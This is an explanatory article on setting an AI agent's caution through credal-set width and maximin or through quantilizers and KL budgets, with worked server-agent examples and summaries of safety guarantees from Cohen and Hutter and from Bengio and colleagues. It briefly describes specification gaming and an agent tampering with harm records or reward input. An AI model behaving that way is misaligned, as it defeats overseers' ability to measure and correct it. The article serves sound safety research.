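# Credal-set width and quantile level as ways to set an AI agent's caution

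## What are credal-set width and quantile level, and how does each make an agent cautious?

An AI agent that plans uses a *world model* to predict what each available action would lead to, then scores the predictions before it acts. The world model may put the chance of an accident too low, and the score may be a *proxy* (a stand-in for what the designer really wants) that leaves out something the designer cares about. Searching hard for the top-scoring action makes both problems worse, because the highest-scoring actions are disproportionately those that the errors make look better than they are.

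Researchers have proposed two ways of making an AI agent cautious, and each has a number that the designer must choose. In the first, the agent uses a set of plausible world models, called a *credal set*, and judges each action by the model under which that action does worst. The designer chooses the set's *width*, meaning how much it contains. In the second, the agent is a *soft optimizer*, which raises its proxy score only to a limited degree and stays close to a distribution of behaviour that the designer already trusts, such as a record of what competent people do. Here the designer chooses a *quantile level* or a *KL budget*.

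Suppose a designer is about to put an agent in charge of a company's servers. The simulator behind the agent's world model covers only some of the ways a change can go wrong, and the agent's score counts finished jobs, which isn't quite what the company wants. The designer knows about both problems but can't fix them before launch, and so has to choose how cautious to make the agent. Caution also gives up some value, and an agent is *over-conservative* when it gives up more than the real risk warrants. In the extreme case, *paralysis*, it only waits or defers.

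### Credal sets and maximin

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing the state of the world b, and that r(a, b) is the reward it would get. Bayesian decision theory sums up the agent's uncertainty in a single probability distribution over states and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out a more general rule, in which a closed convex set κ of distributions replaces the single one:

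$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\left[r(a,b)\right]$$

An agent using *maximin* computes each action's expected reward under every distribution in the credal set, then takes the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. Researchers in imprecise probability call this rule Γ-maximin, and *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) counts it as one of several rules that extend expected utility to credal sets. Another is minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Operations researchers call the credal set an *ambiguity set*. These ideas originated outside AI, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits their foundations to books by Isaac Levi in 1980 and Peter Walley in 1991.

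Requiring a credal set to be closed and convex doesn't change any maximin decision. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its limit points. The expected reward under a mixture is an average of the expected rewards under its components, so a mixture is never worse for the agent than its worst component.

Kosoy illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Each bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they value the bets on the second urn less. A credal set can produce this pattern, but a single probability can't, because the values of the two bets on each urn would have to add up to 100 dollars. Suppose the probability of red in the second urn can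 lie anywhere from 0.5 − t to 0.5 + t. The worst case for a bet on red is the bottom of that interval and the worst case for a bet on black is the top, so each bet is worth 100 × (0.5 − t) dollars. A larger t widens the interval and makes the agent more cautious, lowering the value of each bet from the Bayesian 50 dollars at t = 0 to 30 dollars at t = 0.2 and nothing at t = 0.5.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes the same two extremes for credal sets in general. If the set contains only one distribution, the agent maximises expected value as usual. A set of every possible distribution represents complete ignorance, and maximin then ranks actions by their worst outcome, however unlikely.

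Maximin can choose an action that isn't the best one under any model in the agent's set, so it is not the same as finding the worst model and doing what is best in it. In a coin example from Troffaes, the agent knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Its options include a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure payment of 2.35. The worst-case expected values are 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 for the first, 3 × 0.28 + 2 × 0.72 = 2.28 for the second, and 2.35 for the third, so maximin takes the sure payment (none of the remaining options in the example has a worst-case value above 1.25). Yet the sure payment never has the highest expected value, because the second option beats it when the probability of heads is above 0.35, and the first beats it when that probability is below about 0.41.

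Randomising fixes this case. An agent that takes the first bet one time in five and the second bet otherwise expects 2.4 however the coin lands, which is better than 2.35. Kosoy makes the general point that under maximin a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed one, whereas a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise. The formula has the structure of a game against an opponent who picks the distribution, but Kosoy adds that this opponent is only a mathematical way of representing aversion to uncertainty that nobody can quantify, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

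For a bet on one urn, the width is obvious. World models are more complex, so designers specify the width of a set of them in several ways: as a radius around a best-guess model, as the share of the agent's posterior belief (its belief after seeing the data) that the set must cover, or as a cut-off that excludes the less plausible models.

### Base distributions, quantilizers and KL budgets

The second approach starts from a *base distribution* γ over actions and needs no set of models. For instance, γ might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. In a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked portion of γ, and picks at random from it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal and describes the resulting *quantilizer* as something like a compromise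 between a human and an expected-utility maximizer. The utility function favours useful and perhaps novel strategies, while γ favours familiar ones.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule out in full. Let U be the proxy and let q be a number above 0 and at most 1. Go down the ranking by U, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q, and write a_q for the action at which that happens. The q-quantilizer then chooses action a with probability

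$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above } a_q\\[2pt] 1-\sum_{a'\text{ above }a_q}\gamma(a')/q & \text{if } a=a_q\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below } a_q\end{cases}$$

The middle line only gives the leftover probability to the action at the cut. Dividing by q makes the agent cautious because no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An action that trusted people almost never take therefore remains rare unless q is very small. Carey also notes that the agent simply imitates the base distribution at q = 1 and, as q goes to 0, takes whichever action has the highest proxy score among those with nonzero base probability.

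A rough quantilizer is easy to build. It draws a thousand actions from γ, scores them, keeps the best 1,000 × q, and picks one of them at random. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry, *Quantilization*, nevertheless calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The sampling can't be the obstacle, but finding a trustworthy γ is much harder.

A KL budget limits the same kind of departure by a different measure. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a policy π (here simply a distribution over actions) from γ is

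$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when π and γ agree, and it grows as π moves probability onto actions that are rare under γ. The designer can cap the divergence, or can have the agent maximise the expected proxy minus a penalty coefficient λ times the divergence. The solution to the second version is π(a) proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/λ). Every action that is possible under γ stays possible, and each extra point of proxy score multiplies an action's relative probability by the same factor. As with q, the extremes are imitation, when the cap is zero, and choosing the action with the highest proxy score, when the cap is large enough.

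Putting all the probability on one action a uses ln(1/γ(a)) of the KL budget, where γ(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. This amount doesn't depend on whether the action is safe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that staying close in KL to a uniform base distribution can lead to poor behaviour, because the best policy may put all its probability on one action in each state. With a thousand equally likely actions, committing to any one of them requires a budget of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, even if the action is harmless.

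The two soft limits are related but not equivalent. A q-quantilizer always stays within a KL budget of ln(1/q), since the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 1/q. A policy within that budget can still exceed the ceiling of 1/q on some actions, because the divergence is an average, so smaller ratios on other actions can offset a large one.

A larger width or a larger q makes the agent more cautious, while a larger KL budget makes it less cautious.

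### Four actions on the servers

Suppose the server agent can wait, do a routine job, do an ambitious job, or try a novel shortcut. Each action has a reward, measured in finished work, and a failure subtracts 100 from it. The routine job fails with unknown probability s. The ambitious job is four times as likely to fail and the shortcut twenty times as likely, with both probabilities capped at 1.

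| Action | Base probability | Payoff (the proxy) | Failure probability | Expected value | Value if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine job | 0.40 | 5 | s | 5 − 100s | 4 |
| Ambitious job | 0.09 | 8 | 4s | 8 − 400s | 4 |
| Novel shortcut | 0.01 | 10 | 20s | 10 − 2,000s | −10 |

(The formula for the shortcut holds up to s = 0.05, where failure becomes certain and the value stays at −90.)

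Start with maximin. The credal set contains every model with s between 0 and w, so w is its width. Each action except waiting gets worse as s rises, which means that the worst case is always s = w and the agent only has to compare the expected values at that point. At w = 0 the comparison is between 0, 5, 8 and 10, and the shortcut wins. The choice then changes at three places:

- The shortcut and the ambitious job tie when 10 − 2,000w = 8 − 400w, so w = 2/1,600 = 0.00125.
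- The ambitious and routine jobs tie when 8 − 400w = 5 − 100w, so w = 3/300 = 0.01.
- The routine job ties with waiting when 5 − 100w = 0, so w = 0.05.

The agent tries the shortcut when w is below 0.00125, does the ambitious job when w is between 0.00125 and 0.01, does the routine job when w is between 0.01 and 0.05, and waits when w is above 0.05. With w = 0.02, for instance, the worst-case values are 0 for waiting, 3 for the routine job, 0 for the ambitious job and −30 for the shortcut, so the agent does the routine job. If the true s is 0.01, it earns 5 − 1 = 4.

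Maximin has fewer problems in this example than in the coin example. The same model in the set, s = w, is the worst case for every risky action, so randomising gains nothing, and the action that maximin picks is always the best one under that model. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst case may be a different model for each state or action.

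A quantilizer on the same servers ranks the four actions by payoff alone, ignoring failures, with the shortcut first and waiting last. At q = 0.1, the top slice contains the shortcut, with base probability 0.01, and the ambitious job, with 0.09. Dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so with a true s of 0.01 the agent earns 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. At q = 0.5, the slice also includes all of the routine job, and the agent earns 0.02 × (−10) + 0.18 × 4 + 0.80 × 4 = 3.72. At q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution and earns 0.01 × (−10) + 0.09 × 4 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.50 × 0 = 1.86. At q = 0.01, the slice contains only the shortcut, and the agent loses 10.

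| Agent | Wait | Routine | Ambitious | Shortcut | Expected proxy | True value (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 8.20 | 2.60 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 3.72 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.82 | 1.86 |
| KL budget of 0.693 | 0.066 | 0.459 | 0.376 | 0.099 | 6.29 | 2.35 |
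| Maximin, w = 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

As q rises, the proxy value falls steadily, while the true value rises and then falls. The true value peaks at q = 0.5 in this example, but no q can bring it to 4, because the shortcut ranks first and is therefore always in the top slice. A larger q can make the quantilizer less likely to choose the shortcut, but never rules it out.

The policy in the KL row has the same KL divergence from the base distribution as the quantilizer with q = 0.5, which is ln 2, or about 0.693 (the matching penalty coefficient is about 2.32). Its proxy score is higher because it maximizes that score for the given divergence. But it does so by making the shortcut almost ten times as likely as in the base distribution, while the quantilizer can at most double the shortcut's probability. In this example, the extra proxy score comes with a lower true value.

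The two scales also differ at their cautious ends. If w is large enough, the server agent waits forever and earns 0. When q is 1, it does what the trusted people did, which earns 1.86 on these figures and would earn more or less with different people. At the reckless ends, a maximin agent with w = 0 and a quantilizer with a tiny q both take the shortcut and lose 10.

### What each method needs, and which error it addresses

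Maximin has the best figure in the table, but readers should discount it heavily because the designer had given that agent the loss from a failure, the ratios between the three risks, and an upper limit on s that happened to be correct. The quantilizers had only a payoff ranking and a base distribution in which the shortcut was rare.

Suppose the designer gets one of those facts wrong, and every model in the credal set gives the shortcut the same failure probability as the routine job, s instead of 20s. In these models, the shortcut's expected value becomes 10 − 100s, which beats the routine job's 5 − 100s at every s. The agent with w = 0.02 then takes the shortcut, calculating a worst case of 8, but loses 10 on average. Widening the set doesn't help until w passes 0.1, when the agent stops working altogether. The wider set only adds values of s, the one uncertainty the designer considered,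 so every model in it still has the wrong failure probability for the shortcut relative to the routine job.

Theorists call the missing condition *realizability*, the assumption that the true model is among those the agent considers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a reason to expect this assumption to fail for any agent that is part of the world it models. Such an agent is smaller than its environment and can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it, so the true universe lies outside the agent's hypotheses and several theoretical guarantees no longer hold. A credal set can reduce this problem if it covers the truth, which a set of coarse models may do even when no single detailed model captures it.

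Quantilizers are vulnerable instead to a bad base distribution. Suppose the server logs come from a careless team who used the shortcut 10 per cent of the time, not 1 per cent, and waited correspondingly less. The top tenth of the base distribution is then all shortcut, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 10. Another problem arises if the base distribution is itself produced by machine learning, as it usually would be. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person leaves some probability on odd actions that it can't confidently rule out, and that an optimizer with a KL limit can choose exactly those actions. The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator, based on the principle "Don't do anything I might never do". The drawback is that sometimes no policy may be close to this imitator.

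So the credal-set method needs a set of models that includes something near the truth, and the quantile method needs a distribution of behaviour that is safe to sample from. Which of these a designer is more likely to have depends a good deal on what is wrong with the agent, and it helps to distinguish two kinds of error.

*World-model error* is a mistake about what will happen, such as putting the chance of a server failure at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 5. *Proxy error* is a mistake about what an outcome is worth. The agent predicts the outcome correctly, but its score rates that outcome too highly. One of Carey's experiments showed this error in a simulated car that sits between two hills. The designer wants the car to reach the finish line, but the explicit reward is displacement to the right. The trained agent went to the right-hand hill and stayed there. A better model of the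 physics would not have helped, because the car was already where its reward was highest. This suggests a way to tell the two errors apart. If an agent with a perfect simulator still chooses the bad action, the fault is in the proxy.

A credal set of world models does not by itself protect against proxy error. In the maximin formula, the expectation varies from model to model, but the reward r(a, b) stays fixed. If the score rewards sitting on the right-hand hill, it does so under every model in the set, however wide the set is.

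For a quantilizer, the distinction between proxy error and world-model error matters less. In the server example, the actions would rank the same whether the score left out the cost of failures (a proxy error) or included it while the world model set s to zero (a world-model error). In both cases the shortcut ranks first, and its base probability of 0.01 keeps it rare. Carey notes that another group independently arrived at quantilization while working on planning with learned world models. Their "proxy" was the performance that the learned model predicted, so errors in the model were also errors in the score.

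The two methods are also formally linked, because a quantilizer can be derived as a maximin agent. Carey splits what the designer wants into the explicit reward U and a hidden reward I that nobody wrote down, and looks for the strategy that does best under the worst I. With no limit on I, every strategy can do arbitrarily badly, so he allows only hidden rewards that average at least some −k over the demonstrations. This assumes that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will still mostly act on it. If the hidden reward also has an upper limit, the strategy with the best guarantee is a q-quantilizer for some q. When that limit is zero, the quantilizer's expected hidden losses are at most 1/q times those of the base distribution. The quantilizer's worst case is over a set of reward functions, whereas the server agent's was over world models, and the demonstrations determine which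 reward functions are in the set.

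## How is the width of a credal set chosen for an agent unsure of its world model?

The server agent was unsure about only one number, but an agent that is unsure how its whole environment works has many possible models to consider, and these may differ in kind. A designer with samples from the real environment can use them to compute a radius around a best-guess model, but many agents will face situations that nobody has sampled. Two proposals instead set the width using the agent's own beliefs, by fixing how improbable a model must be before the agent may ignore it.

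### Covering a share of the agent's belief

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that starts with a countable list of world models and prior weights that sum to 1. After every observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of models that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. To form its credal set, the agent adds models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds β. It then applies maximin to that set. The paper calls an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". The agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who sometimes chooses an action for it.

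Suppose the server agent has four models, each with its own value of s:

| Model | Failure probability s | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.158 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The last column is for the next rule. The last model added to the set is always the worst one, so the running total determines what the agent does. With β below 0.5, the agent keeps only model A and tries the shortcut. From 0.5 up to 0.8 it adds B and does the ambitious job, and from 0.8 up to 0.95 it adds C and does the routine job. At 0.95 or above it also adds D, to which it gives only 5% probability. Under D even the routine job loses value on average, so the agent waits.

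An agent's caution can change even when β is fixed, because the credal set changes as the agent learns. If the company's technicians do 100 routine jobs and none fails, Bayes' rule moves the four weights to about 0.69, 0.28, 0.03 and 0.00002. Models A and B now have 97% of the weight between them, so the same 95% pessimistic agent switches from waiting to doing the ambitious job. Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that, if the true model is on the list, every model in the set eventually makes the same predictions as the true model about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour.

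They also prove that, for any β strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, while the agent consults the mentor less and less. These results hold in the limit of infinite time, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there, so they are weak evidence that an agent with a high β will match the mentor by a designer's deadline.

A higher β stops the agent from relying on models that may be wrong, but still lets it depart from its mentor where every plausible model agrees that departing is better. β therefore doesn't measure how closely the agent follows its mentor, which would have made it similar to the quantile level. Cohen and Hutter considered whether it did and found a counterexample. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. At every β the agent ends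 up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer with enough data can tell the agent from the mentor.

### What β must be for a safety guarantee

The β rule comes with a guarantee about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for instance the loss of all the company's backups. The designer doesn't have to describe E to the agent, or even to have thought of it. The bound uses four other quantities:

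- μ is the true environment, which must be one of the agent's models.
- w(μ) is the prior weight that the agent gave to μ.
- μ_E is a gloomier copy of μ. Everything happens as in μ until E occurs, and from then on the reward is zero for ever.
- c_E is the ratio of the two prior weights, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

By Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by an action of its own choosing is at least

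$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The proof depends on keeping the gloomy copy, μ_E, in the credal set. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so the weight of μ_E stays at exactly c_E times the weight of μ. The weight of μ can fall if the true environment happens to produce observations that other models predicted better, but by Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that the weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

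If the weight doesn't drop that far and β is close enough to 1, the models outside the set have less total weight than μ_E alone, so μ_E must be in the set. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, since rewards in this setting run from 0 to 1. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if there isn't one, it leaves the choice to the mentor.

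Suppose the designer tolerates a 1 per cent chance of failure, w(μ) is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the weight of μ always stays above 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of w(μ). The weight of μ_E therefore stays above 10⁻⁷. The set can leave out at most that much of the agent's belief, so β must be at least 1 − 10⁻⁷.

This is far more pessimism than the phrase "95% pessimistic" suggests. The product c_E w(μ) in the bound is the prior weight of μ_E, here 10⁻⁵, and the bound is positive only if 1 − β is smaller than that. For an agent that is 99% pessimistic, 1 − β is 0.01, which is a thousand times too large, so the agent has no guarantee.

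Yet Cohen and Hutter use 99% when they argue, informally, that pessimism needn't reduce performance much. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on a pattern in its observations once it is more than 99% sure that the pattern is real. They suggest asking how often people overlook such patterns, and their hesitant answer is "very often", which would leave the agent plenty of room to outperform its mentor. The argument is plausible at 99%, but at 0.9999999 the agent may use only patterns whose chance of being a coincidence is below one in ten million, and it's much less clear that people overlook many of those.

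A c_E of 0.01 is also generous. Theorem 11 doesn't specify a prior, but theorists often use one that halves a model's weight for each extra bit needed to write the model down. Under that prior, c_E reaches 0.01 only if the event E can be specified in fewer than seven bits. An event that takes 100 bits to specify, about as much as a dozen characters of text, has a c_E of roughly 10⁻³⁰, so β must be within about 10⁻³⁵ of 1. The theorem covers disasters that nobody has described, but any fixed β covers only those that are simple enough relative to the agent's prior.

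Cohen and Hutter are less worried about the factor w(μ), because the mentor could make all the choices for a while before the agent starts. The posterior at the end of that period would serve as the new prior, and it might put quite a large weight on the truth. If that weight rose from 0.001 to 0.5, the required β would fall from 0.9999999 to 0.99995. This period can't raise c_E, however, because μ and μ_E fit the mentor's data equally well as long as E hasn't happened.

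### Keeping every theory above a plausibility cut-off

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a credal set in a *guardrail*, a check on each action that an agent proposes. Each theory in the set assigns a probability to the action causing harm, and the guardrail rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C. The designer therefore chooses both C, which sets how much risk is acceptable, and the width of the set, which determines which theories' estimates count.

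The width is a number α between 0 and 1. Number the theories from most to least probable, given the data Z seen so far, and write P(i_n | Z) for the posterior weight of the n-th. The set is

$$I^{\alpha}=\Big\{\,i_n:\ P(i_n\mid Z)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i_m\mid Z)\Big\}$$

The set includes a theory if the ratio of its weight to the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it is at least α. The last column of the server table gives these ratios. With α = 0.2 the set contains A and B, with α = 0.1 it contains A, B and C, and with α at or below 0.05 it contains all four. A smaller α makes the set wider, so α works in the opposite direction to β.

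Suppose the designer will accept a chance of failure δ, and the true theory i* has prior weight P(i*). Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ × P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. Whenever it's in the set, the guardrail's estimate of harm can't be lower than the true probability. With the same numbers as before, δ = 0.01 and P(i*) = 0.001, the condition is α < 10⁻⁵.

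That cut-off is looser than the β rule's 10⁻⁷ by a factor of exactly 1/c_E, which is 100 here. Bengio and colleagues' theories already include a probability of harm, so only the true theory has to stay in the set. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't know which events are harmful, so its set must also keep the pessimistic copy. But the looser cut-off requires somebody to build a source of data that carries information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

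The α rule can also give a much smaller set for the same protection. Suppose a few leading theories hold 60 per cent of the belief and 100,000 fringe theories share the other 40 per cent, with 0.000004 each. A cut-off of α = 10⁻⁵ excludes every fringe theory, because each is below the cut-off and the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall that low. A β rule that leaves out less than 10⁻⁵ of the total belief can drop only two fringe theories and must keep the other 99,998.

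No proof can justify a larger α without further assumptions, because the underlying bound on how far the true theory's weight may fall is tight. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that differ only about the first observation. The true theory gives one possible result a probability of 1 per cent, and its rival gives it 100 per cent. If that result occurs, the true theory's weight drops to about a hundredth of its prior value and stays there permanently, because the two theories agree about every later observation.

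In both papers, the models also predict what counts as good or bad, so a wider credal set can sometimes help with proxy error. It couldn't in the maximin formula given earlier, which kept the reward fixed across models. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories of a harm signal, one in which it means that harm has occurred and another in which it means only that somebody has recorded harm. The two fit the data equally well until the recording breaks down. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set, and if tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. Cohen and Hutter describe a similar case in which an agent is unsure whether its reward is the operators' satisfaction or merely the number they type, though they present it as informal motivation and not a result. In both cases, a wider set helps only if the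 correct reading is already among the models.

### The guardrail in an experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the α rule on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The agent knows the features but has to infer the hidden list from noisy rewards. If a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the game "explodes" and the episode ends. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with safety, because the most rewarding actions are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

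In the experiment, the guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but also earned little reward, even when the threshold C was lenient. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the harm probabilities over all theories instead of using a credal set, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore confirms that α controls caution, but it is weak evidence that any setting of α beats ordinary Bayesian averaging.

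The threshold C mattered too. One guardrail in the comparison "cheated" by using the true theory, so its harm estimates contained no error. It prevented nearly all deaths when C was small, but deaths were frequent at C = 0.1. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying at some point.

The hidden list had 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely values, so the prior weight of the truth was 1/1,024. This number is usually unknown, but the experimenters knew it because they had written the game. A 99 per cent guarantee would have needed an α below 0.00001, and any α above about 0.001 comes with no guarantee. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guaranteed. This is weak evidence that the theory is needlessly strict, because most of those overestimates concerned fairly safe actions. When an action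 had a true harm probability of 0.5, and so was the kind the guardrail exists to stop, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

### The prior weight of the truth

Outside a game of the experimenters' own making, nobody knows the prior weight of the truth. The designer can look up the weight of every model on the list but doesn't know which of them is the true one. Both guarantees depend on this number in the same way. With δ and c_E at 0.01, the settings must be:

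| Prior weight of the truth | Largest share the β rule may leave out | α must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.000001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | no setting works | no setting works |

Overestimating the prior weight can badly weaken the safety guarantee, because the failure probability that the bound allows is inversely proportional to that weight. If the real weight is a hundredth of what the designer assumed, a 1 per cent bound on the chance of failure rises to 100 per cent. Guessing low is safer, but it widens the set and may leave the agent with no action it is willing to take. With α set to 10⁻⁸, for example, the agent has to take account of harms predicted by theories that are almost certainly false. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions,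 and no one has bounded how much they could restrict an agent.

In the last row of the table, realizability fails, and the agent's confidence can then be badly misleading. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two wrong theories, which could, for example, put the chance of heads at 70 per cent and 30 per cent. The agent's belief shifts randomly between the two, and each theory holds almost all of it infinitely often. At those moments, a β of 0.99 leaves only one theory in the set. The set is narrow and looks well supported, but it excludes the truth, and more data from the same coin won't fix this.

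Even with a good prior, an agent built with machine learning can only estimate the posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues think neural networks trained for the purpose could do this quickly enough, but they note that finding the members of the α set is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. The guarantees hold for exact weights, and a cut-off of 10⁻⁵ is of little use if the estimates can be wrong by more than that.

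### Choosing the set without a prior

A designer who doesn't trust the prior could make the set so wide that the truth is certain to be in it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, include this as the extreme case of a research programme for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a system has a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. They rank ways of making the world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

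- Level 0 has no world model, and leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data.
- Level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can see inside.
- Level 2 uses machine learning to generate models of cause and effect. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3 uses models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited.
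- Level 4 uses models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 also has no world model, but this time because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Only the top level fixes a width. Levels 1 to 4 grade how far people can check a model, and a model at any of those levels could have a wide or narrow range of uncertainty. The Level 2 test still helps with the problem of the prior, because people can look up the weight of a good scientific model even though they can't look up the weight of the true one. If the system gives almost no credence to a theory that experts consider well established, its prior is probably bad in other places too. But the test can't supply the value of w(μ) needed for the bounds.

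At Level 5 the prior no longer matters, because the set contains the truth whatever the truth is. But few useful statements hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that the server agent never sends a delete command without a second password, but not that a particular deletion is harmless, since in some possible world the deleted file is the only copy of something important.

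The 2024 paper proposes choosing the level separately for each part of the system. A designer might require Level 5 for the sensors and accept a weaker model of the social world. People are too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable, so the paper recommends using a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier confirm that the system is safe under every one of them. This is effectively a credal set, though the paper does not call it one, and it cites earlier work by Kosoy as one source for the mathematics. Dalrymple had outlined a similar design in 2022 under the name "open agency architecture", in which AI systems help to build a formal world model and a verifier checks plans against it before anyone carries them out. The 2024 paper asks that a model cover all future effects that matter for safety and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, but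 it gives no formula for how many behaviours to include.

A designer can allow for a model that may be wrong by bounding its probability of error at each step. If that probability is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. The designer still has to estimate ε, which for novel situations is about as hard to know as the prior weight of the true model.

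Operations researchers have a rule for setting the width that needs no prior over whole models. In *The Price of Robustness*, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004) assume that the planner knows a normal value for each uncertain parameter and the furthest it could stray from that value. The width is then a budget Γ, the number of parameters that may take their worst values at once. It ranges from 0, where the plan relies on every normal value, to the total number of parameters n, where the plan allows for all of them taking their worst values together. In between, the planner prepares for the worst choice of Γ parameters, and a fractional budget lets one more parameter move part of the way to its worst value. The robust version of a linear programme is also a linear programme, so it remains practical to solve.

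Suppose the server agent has to reserve time for 100 maintenance jobs, each of which takes an hour, give or take half an hour. With Γ = 0 it reserves 100 hours, and with Γ = 100 it reserves 150. Bertsimas and Sim prove that if the parameters vary independently and symmetrically around their normal values, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

For 100 jobs, a budget of Γ = 31 brings this below 1 per cent, and the agent needs to reserve only 115.5 hours. A sharper version of their bound cuts the budget to about 24 and the reservation to about 112 hours. The required budget grows with the square root of the number of independent parameters, n, so the planner has to allow for a smaller share of them as n increases.

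The budget also makes the set non-rectangular. With Γ = n, each parameter can take its worst value regardless of the others. With a smaller Γ, a job that overruns leaves less of the budget for other jobs. This excludes the cases in which everything happens to go wrong at once, which account for much of the caution in a full worst-case plan.

In exchange, the designer has to trust the ranges and the assumption of independence. Delays to separate jobs may well be independent, but an AI agent's errors about the world often have a common cause. If a failing disc slows every job on the servers, all 100 can run half an hour over. The agent then needs 150 hours, and a budget of 31 leaves it 34.5 hours short. Similarly, a mechanism missing from the world model can distort many of the model's parameters at once.

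## How is a quantile level or KL budget chosen?

The designer of a soft optimizer needs to consider how much harm the trusted behaviour already does, because a quantilizer can multiply that harm by at most a known factor. The designer doesn't have to say how probable any world model is.

### From a tolerable cost to a quantile level

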